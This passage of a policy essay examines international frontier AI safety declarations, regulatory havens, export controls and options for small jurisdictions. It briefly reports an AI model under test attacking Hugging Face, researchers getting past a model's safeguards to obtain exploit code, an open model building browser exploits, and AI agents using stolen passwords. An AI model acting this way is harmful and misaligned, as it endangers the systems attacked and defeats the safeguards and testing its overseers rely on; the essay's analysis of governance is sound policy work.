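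The drafters may have disagreed about verification, meaning ways for one country or company to check another's claims. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Élysée, the French president's office, adds verification. The Nordic text had also called for verification, so Norway or Finland might have requested the addition, but any other participant could equally have done so. Neither version specifies who would do the verifying.

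The Paris declaration's most useful addition is its promise of shutdown mechanisms, which covers models that developers are still training or using only internally. The summer's incidents happened during testing, before any release, so the Nordic text's focus on testing before deployment could have missed some of the danger. But having a way to stop a model doesn't determine when a developer must stop it, and the declaration wouldn't clearly have required OpenAI's staff to stop the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

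### States and firms missing from Paris

Canada's version lists six states and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch version, published the next day, lists nine of each. The Dutch version adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. Four of the nine states (Bahrain, Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone) have fewer than ten million people, but none is a microstate.

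Only five of the 20 countries that first signed the Call, for which Norway and Finland gathered support in September, appear on the later Dutch list. Singapore, Germany, Denmark, Estonia and Iceland are among those absent, as is the European Commission. They might have had too little time to agree, or thought the text too weak. The Commission might also have hesitated to sign a declaration alongside companies that it may soon investigate.

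The United States and China didn't sign either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, so the US government was at least willing to listen. Two of the three leading American developers signed the declaration, but the third, Google DeepMind, didn't. Meta and the Chinese developers are also missing from the list.

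CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc also points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. If OpenAI found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the declaration would call for OpenAI to disclose known risks, but it doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before it shouldn't be released.

### Whether the Nordic campaign made the difference

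The declaration cites the Call, but there is little evidence that specific features of the declaration came from it. Common standards, independent evaluation and incident reporting had appeared in many earlier texts. The most distinctive Nordic idea, an institution that would bring states together when models cross capability thresholds, is not in the declaration.

The summer's incidents better explain why governments acted in the autumn. The Call cites them, and Støre said the developers' warnings had made him contact other leaders. On the day the Call was launched, according to Aguirre, the UN's scientific panel warned that AI safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face. Given that much alarm, governments would very likely have issued some joint statement even if Norway and Finland had done nothing.

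France's role better explains why companies signed. It had hosted the 2025 summit and, as G7 chair in 2026, the Evian meeting, which the Paris declaration also cites. In September, Macron had called at the UN for stronger controls, although France hadn't signed the Nordic text. He could also offer companies a meeting with several large governments at the start of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference. Mistral AI, one of the signatories, is based in France, which gave him a closer relationship with the industry than Støre or Stubb had.

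The companies' preferences probably shaped the declaration too. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the UN Security Council that they wanted international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The declaration's commitments on evaluation and reporting largely match those requests. The declaration left out the international institution, which would have been much harder for the companies and the United States to accept.

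The Nordic initiative may still have helped. It showed Macron that 20 governments, including Kenya, South Africa and Türkiye, would publicly support controls on frontier AI. It also gave Norway and Finland a reason to go to Paris and press for stronger wording. Early drafts of the declaration could show whether they succeeded. Without that evidence, it seems most likely that governments in Paris would have agreed on a similar text anyway, perhaps with fewer small states taking part and no mention of verification.

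Neither the Call nor the declaration is known to have changed a developer's conduct, and no company has publicly cited either as its reason for delaying a model. The declaration was only a month old in early December, so this could change, especially if evaluators publish results in the promised format or a government asks a signatory to honour its shutdown commitment.

### What Norway has done since the Call

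Norway's continued work on AI safety makes its campaign more credible than a single signature would. In October, its government was preparing an AI safety strategy, according to Urke (2026), in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* ("Norway wants to contribute to AI control"). Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

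According to the same article, ministers from the region want to cooperate more closely on buying cloud connectivity because their countries depend too heavily on a few providers. The eight countries, which have about 34 million people between them, could also write a joint safety requirement into their AI purchases, though they haven't announced a plan to do so. Developers would find a joint requirement harder to ignore than a rule from Norway alone.

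Norway has also looked for help with its shortage of expertise. On 12 November it signed a statement with Britain, agreeing to explore closer cooperation on testing and evaluation between the UK's AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal rights or obligations, but it could give Norwegian officials access to people who regularly test frontier models, which supporting the Call would not do.

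The relationship may also help Norway in negotiations. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. No small state is a full member in its own right. The joint statement commits Norway and Britain to look for ways their initiatives can support each other in international forums, so Norway might be able to get the idea of a verification body discussed at the G20 through Britain.

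## Whether frontier AI could move to a haven

Declarations like the one in Paris cover only those who sign them, so a developer that disliked stricter rules might look for a country that had stayed out. Small jurisdictions have attracted casinos and crypto exchanges in this way. For frontier AI, the fear rests on four premises:

1. Strict rules cost developers enough to make leaving worthwhile.
2. Developers can move the activity that the rules restrict.
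3. Some small jurisdiction would accept the risk of hosting them.
4. The developers' home state would not stop the move.

All four conditions have to hold. Some small government would plausibly take the risk, but it is much less plausible that a developer could move the training of a frontier model there, or that the US or Chinese government would allow it.

### What a developer would save by leaving

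Today's safety laws cost too little to make companies as large as Anthropic move a laboratory. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A rule that cost $5 million a year to follow would add roughly one hour's spending a year.

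The EU's AI Act applies to developers wherever they are based, so moving would help a company avoid only rules tied to where it has its seat or trains its models. If a large state capped the size of training runs, or halted a company's training for six months after an incident like last summer's, escaping the rule could be worth billions of dollars. No large state has such a law, so developers don't currently have this incentive to move, but they could if governments became much stricter.

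### Chips, power, capital and staff

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips working together and a great deal of electricity to power them. The figures below for American sites are estimates from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), based on sources such as satellite images and permits. They exclude power for cooling.

| Site or country | What the figure measures | Megawatts |
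|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Anthropic and Amazon) | Capacity in November 2026 | 1,037 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Capacity in November 2026 | 946 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | Capacity in November 2026 | 824 |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Planned capacity in 2028 | 2,263 |
| Narvik, Norway | First phase, as announced in 2025 | 230 |
| Singapore | All data centres in the country, 2024 | About 1,400 |
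| Iceland | Average output of all power stations | About 2,300 |

The Wisconsin site at full power, including cooling, would need more electricity than Iceland generates. Singapore's total is large, but it is spread across more than 70 data centres that mostly do ordinary work for banks, shops and governments. Amazon has run cloud data centres in Bahrain since 2019, but the country has no known site as large as Wisconsin's. Norway is the most plausible host of the four because its power stations produce about 18,000 MW on average, mostly from hydropower. Even there, a site like Wisconsin's would take more than a tenth of the national supply.

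Chips are at least as concentrated. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which researchers use as a unit of measurement.

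The computing capacity a haven would have to match is also growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a small country that took two years to match today's record would then have about a tenth of the capacity of the largest site.

Capital is less of an obstacle, because the host government wouldn't have to provide it. A frontier site costs tens of billions of dollars to build, and Anthropic is spending on computing at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, about the size of Iceland's economy. But investors would pay for a site in Iceland if they expected a good return. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that some frontier developers rent most of their computing power from other companies. A developer could therefore in principle move without building anything, if it found a haven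 where someone else had already installed enough chips.

Staff can relocate, but a developer that moved to a microstate would need many of them to be willing to do so. It would be asking well-paid researchers to leave their homes and colleagues while its competitors in California offered them jobs.

Frontier developers already build in small US states. The five largest sites that Epoch AI expects by 2028 are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee, each with fewer than ten million people. Developers chose these states for power, land and tax breaks more than for loose AI rules. Still, a developer that wanted to avoid a strict Californian rule on training would find one of them far more convenient than Bahrain, and would remain under federal control there.

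### How export controls follow the chips

The United States regulates trade in advanced chips even when they are made and used elsewhere. Taiwanese factories produce most of them, but with American designs, software or equipment, and the US government claims authority over foreign products made this way. Its rules also cover re-exports. Since 2023 it has required a licence to send its most advanced chips to Bahrain and most other Gulf states, so a company that bought such chips for a data centre in Norway would need one to ship them on to Bahrain. The same rules cover companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate, so a Chinese developer couldn't avoid them by opening an Icelandic subsidiary.

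Washington can also limit a whole country's access to advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited most countries to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, unless they negotiated better terms. The rule exempted 18 allies, including Norway but not Iceland, Singapore or Bahrain. Iceland's basic allowance would have been about 3% of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

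The United Arab Emirates shows what a host can do with American consent, though at about 11 million people it is slightly too large to count as small here. It is planning a 5,000 MW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 needed American approval for the chips, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of what were then Nvidia's newest, with security and reporting conditions. The United States can withhold later shipments if it objects to how G42 uses the first.

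Some chips get past the export controls. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). But a haven would need many times that amount, and satellites can see a frontier data centre. Hardware controls are weaker against a foreign company that rents computing time over the internet, because no chips cross a border.

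### Whether a small host would accept the risk

A small host would keep the fees, while most of the potential harm would fall elsewhere. El Salvador's protection for registered developers suggests that at least one small government is willing to give up some safety to attract investment.

The places that could host a large site have more to lose by becoming havens. In September, Norway, Iceland, Bahrain and Singapore all signed the Nordic call for control of frontier AI. Having just asked for mandatory testing, they would find it awkward to advertise an exemption from it. A large data centre also competes with households and factories for electricity. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, largely because of the power and land they used.

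These are weak safeguards. The Call asked little of the governments that signed it, tax havens tend to be well-governed places that care about their reputations, and a developer needs only one willing host. The third premise is therefore probably true, particularly for a government that believed the developer would go elsewhere if it refused.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In early June 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Winter-Levy and colleagues note that less than two weeks later the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users. The episode is the best evidence so far of how much control a home government has over a frontier developer.

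On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

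The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that an administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities.

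On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "significant progress" in a letter reported by Fortune. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests than before. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with computing power for the government's own tests and research.

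The government also pressed OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, so it was not just retaliating against one company. OpenAI agreed but did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

The order lasted 18 days and supports only limited conclusions. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the government gave way because comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. According to Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the controls were also unprecedented, so no court had tested them. It is debatable whether letting a foreigner use a model that stays in an American data centre counts as an export.

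These doubts matter less for a developer that wanted to leave. To run or improve its model abroad, it would have to send the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. Sending weights is much closer to an ordinary export of technology than answering a foreigner's question. A similar ban on foreign employees would also make it hard to staff a laboratory abroad. Anthropic complied with the order within hours, even though it strongly disagreed with it.

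A developer's home country might still allow a move that served the country's own interests, as the United States did when it allowed chips to go to Abu Dhabi. But the first and fourth premises are hard to satisfy together, because a government that imposed a costly safety rule would probably care enough to stop companies from escaping it. If the rule came from California instead, the federal government might sympathise with the developer, but the developer could just move to another American state.

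### Activities that move more easily than training

Most of what happens to a model after training needs far less equipment, and some of it needs only a registered office.

A company in a small jurisdiction could host models whose weights are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls work only at certain chokepoints. According to an article in Lawfare, American politicians are debating whether to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions. If the restrictions passed, a host in a small jurisdiction could offer the same models to American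 customers over the internet. HavenCo failed partly because few people needed a server outside the law, but a ban on popular models could create that need.

The company that bears legal responsibility can move to a haven by filing papers. A developer could keep its researchers and chips in California while a subsidiary in the haven, with few assets, signed the contracts with users. Shipowners have long put each vessel in a separate company for similar reasons. A victim could still sue the parent company at home, but would first have to show that the parent was responsible. With lawsuits less of a threat, the developer would have less reason to test its models carefully.

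Data is even easier to copy to another country. Since 2021, Singapore's copyright law has allowed companies to copy works for computer analysis, including for profit, if they have lawful access to them, and a contract can't remove that right. The Isle of Man's data foundations compete by offering data owners more control. Both could influence where developers prepare their training data, but neither affects whether they test the finished model. The EU also expects developers that offer models there to respect its copyright rules, wherever the training took place.

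Companies that run AI agents can also move, because they can use other companies' models over the internet. But they still depend on those models. An agent company in Singapore that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to it on 12 June, as everyone else did.

### How China and the United States responded to Manus

Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind the AI agent Manus, is a good test of what a move to Singapore achieves. It began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, which browses the web and writes reports, and soon raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated in Singapore, which let it avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules*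 (2026).

The move took only a few months, partly because Manus didn't train frontier models and had no giant data centre to leave behind. It also paid off at first, when Meta bought the company on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion, about four times its earlier valuation.

China then ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. Meta complied, and from the start of June it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the purchase, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). China Money Network reported that by September the founders were back in control and there was talk of the Chinese company Tencent becoming the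 largest shareholder.

American policy had given Manus a reason to leave China. Becoming a Singaporean company solved that problem, but Chinese policy still affected it. China probably had leverage over both Manus and Meta, since Manus's founders had built the company in China and Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese businesses.

Manus moved for access to American money, so its case doesn't show that AI companies move to escape safety rules. China didn't visibly stop the move. It acted months later, after an American company had bought the technology. A developer that moved to a small state and stayed independent might therefore be left alone for some time. But a frontier developer would attract attention much sooner than Manus did as a start-up with a new agent.

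### Why falling costs are the best reason to worry

The figures on chips and power concern frontier models, but a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. A certain level of skill at hacking or biology may be enough to cause a disaster, and the cost of reaching that level falls every year even as the cost of leading the field rises. A haven that could never host the best model might later host one as capable as today's best.

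The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years.

Roodman's figure is for using models, but training them also gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. To take invented numbers, if the cost of training a model to a given level of capability fell by three quarters each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $16 million in three years, and a small data centre in Iceland could probably train it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly notes that China's DeepSeek released highly competitive open models although export controls limited its chips.

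Open models reduce the entry cost further, because their users don't pay for the original training. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, used security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A company in a haven could run such a model today without employing anyone who knows how to train one.

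A haven would add to the risk from cheap, dangerous models, because a legal company there could raise money, hire specialists, advertise and openly sell a dangerous service to thousands of customers. A criminal gang would find this much harder. But such models would be a problem even without havens, since if anyone can download a model, a criminal can run it in Paris or Chicago. Defenders would also have stronger models than the attackers, although that helps only if they repair flaws in time.

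Whether frontier AI moves to havens depends partly on the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives, which Winter-Levy and colleagues call the "frontier premium". If the gap stays wide, havens will attract mostly less capable services, and control of chips will remain a strong restraint. If it narrows, an article in Just Security is probably right that export controls can slow others down but can't determine who leads.

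### Signs that a haven was forming

A large new data centre in a small country wouldn't be enough evidence that frontier AI developers were moving there to avoid regulation, because cheap power would explain it just as well.

| What to look for | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| A developer trains its best model mainly in a small country with looser rules | Cheap electricity or government subsidies |
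| Senior researchers move there, and the company keeps its weights there | Tax or immigration rules |
| A local host keeps offering a model or agent after larger countries restrict it | The host hasn't yet had time to comply |
| A little-known company there trains a model that reaches a dangerous capability | It adapted an open model from elsewhere |
| The home state approves the move or does nothing for months | It expects to keep control through chips or investors |

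If several companies moved soon after a strict rule took effect, and the rule covered most of them, the rule would be a more likely reason than cheap electricity. As of December 2026, no frontier developer is known to have moved its main training or research to a small country. Hosting that is restricted elsewhere is likely to appear first, because a company could set it up within weeks of a ban, using rented chips and model weights that anyone can download.

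## Proposals for safety rules in small jurisdictions and their risks

A small jurisdiction can become a haven by leaving developers alone, but if it wants stricter safety rules, it has to influence companies that have little reason to be there. Few governments in that position have tried. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the AI rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Singapore and Switzerland. Only 22% of the provisions it identified were in binding law. Outside the EU and, to some extent, South Korea, almost none required developers to do anything before releasing a model.

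A small jurisdiction that wants to go further has five options. The costs below are rough estimates that assume $200,000 a year for each specialist, including overheads.

| Route | Who would have to comply | Likeliest point of failure | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or licence | Developers, and local organisations that use their models | Foreign developers leave | $2 million a year for ten specialists |
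| Liability | Developers that local victims sue | Foreign courts refuse to enforce the judgment | Under $500,000 a year, without lawsuits abroad |
| Pooled market access | Developers that sell to any member | Members drop out or disagree | $4 million a year, shared |
| Home for evaluators or an incident register | Local users of AI, and developers only if they agree | Developers withhold access or information | $1 million a year for a register, tens of millions for a testing institute |
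| Model law | Nobody, until a legislature adopts it | No legislature adopts it | $600,000 once, for three people's work over a year |

### A ban or licence within the territory

A government can prohibit certain models in its territory or allow them only under licence. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to require one licence to develop a system and another to release it. Nobody would apply for a development licence in a microstate, because nobody develops frontier models there. Developers would apply for a release licence only if the market justified the effort.

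New Zealand's ban on nuclear weapons is the closest historical case. The country had about 3.3 million people and no nuclear weapons of its own. In 1985 it turned away an American destroyer because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons, and in 1987 parliament wrote the ban into law. The United States suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand, and no American warship visited again until 2016. The ban changed where American ships went, but there is no sign that it changed how many weapons the United States kept. A small state's ban on a frontier model would probably also change where the developer sold the model without changing how the developer built it.

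Sceptics call a ban symbolic if nobody in the country could build the banned system anyway. In 2026, Britain debated a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that humans might be unable to control. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to adopt such a ban. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 British lawmakers asked the prime minister to support a bill banning superintelligence, but the government said this was not the right approach.

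The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the power and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the risk of a lawsuit is not a ban on training. The shortage of data centres may not last, since the government expects British capacity to at least double between 2024 and 2030.

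Narayan's argument about infrastructure is much stronger for a microstate, where a ban would have almost no downside and almost no effect today. It could still be a worthwhile precaution. If the cost of training a dangerous model keeps falling, a company might one day want to train one on a small island, and the government would find it easier to refuse if a ban were already law.

A licence can also apply to local organisations that use AI. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer (2024), in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, argue that small jurisdictions could realistically enforce rules against these users, who are numerous, local and less powerful than the developers. Existing regulators could do some of this work. Deasey-Weinstein, in *When the framework doesn't fit*, explains that the Cayman Islands, with 89,000 people, plans to add AI to the work of its financial regulator and ombudsman because a separate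 AI regulator would make no sense at that scale. If the financial regulator told banks to use only independently tested models, they would probably obey, because they need their licences. Schwab and colleagues found that guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates works this way, although it isn't formally binding.

### Liability for harm suffered there

A liability law would not require inspectors. It could let residents sue a developer whose model harmed them, and the prospect of paying damages would give the developer a reason to test more carefully. The EU considered a directive on AI liability but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for one after the recent incidents with AI agents.

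Nicaragua's experience shows what is likely to go wrong. In the 1970s, American companies supplied and used the pesticide DBCP on Nicaraguan banana plantations, and it was later linked to sterility in workers. In 2000 the country passed Special Law 364 to help the workers sue. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2011) explains that the law did not let defendants rebut its presumption about the harm DBCP caused. A Nicaraguan court then ordered Dow and Dole to pay a group of workers $97 million, an average of about $647,000 per worker.

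The workers had to collect the money in the United States, where the companies had their assets. A federal court in Florida refused to enforce the judgment in 2009. Opinio Juris' *The Link Between Enforcing Judgments and Denial of Justice Claims?* (2009) quotes the judge as writing that the law "unfairly discriminates against a handful of foreign defendants". An appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011. According to Justia's *Miguel Sanchez Osorio, et al v. Dow Chemical Company, et al* (2011), it found among other things that the Nicaraguan court had lacked jurisdiction and that the proceedings had not met due process requirements.

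A small state could avoid some of these problems by writing a law that covers local and foreign companies alike, uses ordinary court procedures and lets the developer dispute the cause of the harm. Suppose a criminal used an AI model to shut down a local hospital. The hospital would have to show which model the criminal used, but the developer would hold the records. The law could let a judge assume that the developer's model was involved if the developer refused to hand over its logs, and let the developer rebut that assumption by producing them.

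Even a fair law could be hard to enforce. If the developer had never done business in the country, an American judge might decide that the country's court had no authority over it and refuse to enforce the judgment. A small EU member would have a better chance, because other member states normally enforce its judgments and several developers have subsidiaries in Dublin. Aguirre also wants criminal liability for executives, but a microstate could rarely arrest them unless they visited.

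### Market access pooled among several states

In *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, Shareef, a former technology minister of the Maldives, argues that a very small island state will never be able to audit a frontier model by itself. He notes that data protection authorities in such countries have one to five technical staff, and that the countries' contracts are too small to matter to a global supplier. He recommends that these countries share technical staff and bargain together through bodies such as the Caribbean Community and the Pacific Islands Forum.

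Pacific states have already done this with tuna. Eight of them, including Nauru, Tuvalu and Palau, belong to the Parties to the Nauru Agreement. They limit the number of days boats may fish in their waters and sell those days to foreign fleets. IntraFish, a seafood trade publication, reported that their tuna revenue rose from $60 million to more than $450 million in six years. All but Papua New Guinea are small, and for decades they had negotiated from a weak position with fleets from much larger countries.

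An AI pool would have less bargaining power than the tuna pool because developers need access to small states less than fishing fleets do. *How Pacific Island nations built one of the world's largest sustainable tuna fisheries* (Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency, 2024) reports that most of the region's catch comes from the waters of coastal states, while in nearly all other oceans the tuna is on the high seas. A fleet that refused to pay would therefore lose access to most of the region's fish, but a developer that refused to deal with the same eight states would lose only a tiny share of its customers.

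Pooling also might not change the model itself. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that developers can satisfy AI rules separately in each market more easily than they could privacy rules, because they can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that come with it. The counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a different version for each market would be expensive. A pool that wants to affect people outside its member jurisdictions should therefore ask for measures that apply to the model.

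Small states could also work together on technical standards. Hacker and colleagues point out that standards bodies usually give each country's national body one vote, and that compliance with certain standards can count as compliance with the EU's AI Act. A group of small states that sent a few good engineers to standards meetings could influence a rule that the EU would then enforce. But the developers can send far more engineers, and the work takes years.

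### A legal home for evaluators or an incident register

A small state could offer independent evaluators a legal seat, protection from lawsuits over honest findings, and strict rules on confidential information. The closest precedent is Estonia's cyber defence centre, whose best-known work came mostly from foreign experts. Unlike the centre's legal scholars, evaluators would need access to unreleased models, and a host government with no frontier developer cannot order anyone to provide it. Testing is also expensive. According to Hacker and colleagues, in 2024 the EU planned to spend €46.5 million on its AI Office, and Britain had earmarked €116 million for its AI safety institute.

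An incident register would be cheaper and fill a gap. In all the rules that Schwab and colleagues studied, each organisation reports only on its own model or service, and no public body is responsible for combining the reports. Suppose a bank in one country, a hospital in another and a university in a third each noticed an AI agent using a stolen password. Each might treat this as a minor fault. A register that received all three reports could show that the agents ran on the same model, or that several developers' models had the same weakness.

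A reporting duty has four parts: the recipient, the trigger, the deadline and the penalty for not reporting. Schwab and colleagues found only three provisions that specify both a deadline and a penalty. A small state could specify all four parts for its own banks, hospitals and ministries, and could also require reports of near misses, which no binding rule in the study covers. It could invite developers to report too, but could seldom penalise them for refusing.

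The register could still affect developers if its reports went to a body with more power. Schwab and colleagues suggest using the same categories of harm as the EU's code of practice and sharing the data with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information and restrict a model. But the AI Office would have to find the reports useful, and a country outside the EU couldn't make it act on them.

### A model law written to be copied

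A small state could also write a law mainly for other countries to adopt. No small jurisdiction is known to have succeeded at this with a binding technology law. Singapore's influence on ASEAN's AI guide is the closest case, but that guide is voluntary.

Model laws have spread more widely when an international body drafted them. The UN's commission on trade law published one on electronic commerce in 1996. Singapore was among the first countries to enact it, in 1998, and more than 80 have since passed laws based on or influenced by it. A small state might therefore do better to help an international body draft a model law on frontier AI and then adopt it early, so that other governments could see it working.

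There may be some demand for such a text. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted bills with demanding duties for AI developers, though none has passed. Schwab and colleagues found that 58% of the instruments they studied regulate general-purpose AI without defining it. A clear definition, a standard form for test results and a short list of duties would help a government with few specialists. But if every country that adopted the text changed the form, developers would face many slightly different rules.

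### A testing law in a state of 400,000 people

Suppose a country of 400,000 people bans the sale of any new frontier model until evaluators have tested it for dangerous capabilities. As before, the developer earns $1.6 million a year there, and separate tests would cost it $5 million a year. The government also needs about ten specialists to judge the results, at a total of $2 million a year, which is more than the developer earns there.

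If a small state passes a safety law alone, the developer will probably withdraw the model there. Many residents will still reach it through a VPN, while ministries and hospitals, which have to obey the law, will lose access. The law will therefore mostly affect the most careful users. It also won't stop someone abroad from using the same model to attack the state's hospitals.

If the state accepts tests from another country, the developer sends in a report it already has, perhaps for $50,000, and two officials can check it. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes agreements of this kind, under which a system certified in one region could operate in another. Ordinary product testing already works this way. National accreditation bodies vouch for testing laboratories and recognise one another's work through international arrangements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026),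 an index that compares countries, counts membership of these arrangements as a sign that a country is ready to recognise foreign AI certificates.

Foreign evaluations of frontier AI usually don't produce a pass or fail result that a small state could recognise. Eleven of the jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study have created a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Most of the rules specify a type of test but not an acceptable result. The state would have to write its own condition, for example that the evaluators had access to the final version and that the developer had dealt with every serious problem they found.

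The state would also need a plan in case the foreign tests are wrong or stop. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) advised Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators but keep the power to act directly in an emergency. A microstate could do the same by naming several acceptable evaluators and keeping the power to suspend a model in its own ministries, banks and hospitals.

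Recognition keeps tested models available, so the law affects only a model that nobody has tested properly. Its developer would probably leave such a small market rather than commission tests for it. That would reduce local use of the model but not make it safer elsewhere.

Finally, suppose nineteen similar states join. Together they have eight million people and are worth $32 million a year to the developer. A shared office of 20 specialists costs each government $200,000 a year. The developer applies once, and a joint committee decides for all the states.

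The developer could weaken the pool by offering some members free services or a data centre if they left. If the rule cost $5 million, the developer would stay in the market until only three members remained. If it cost $25 million, the developer would leave after five members had left, because the other fifteen would be worth only $24 million. The states would therefore do best to start with a cheap rule in an area that larger regulators have neglected. Singapore and Japan's joint exercise found that safeguards were often weaker in languages other than English, so the pool could require tests in its members' own languages. The developer might then fix weaknesses that also affect speakers of those languages elsewhere.

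### The case for and against acting alone

The Future of Life Institute's proposal that every country should exclude unsafe companies makes more sense as a collective strategy than as advice to a single microstate. If many countries did so, developers would lose substantial revenue. Even Leicht, who is sceptical of this approach, grants in *The Awareness Gap* that regulation across large parts of the world that AI leaves behind would provide some leverage. But the first microstate to act bears the disadvantages of a policy that works only if others follow.

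People who advise governments outside the main AI powers argue more modestly that national laws are a safety net in case global agreement fails, and that ministries and police forces often decide whether AI harms people. Few experts work on these countries, so one good submission can change a government's policy. Their argument is convincing for local misuse of AI, such as unfair automated welfare decisions, but much less so for a catastrophe that begins in an American laboratory. A local law could help the country prepare for such an accident or recover from it, but probably not prevent it.

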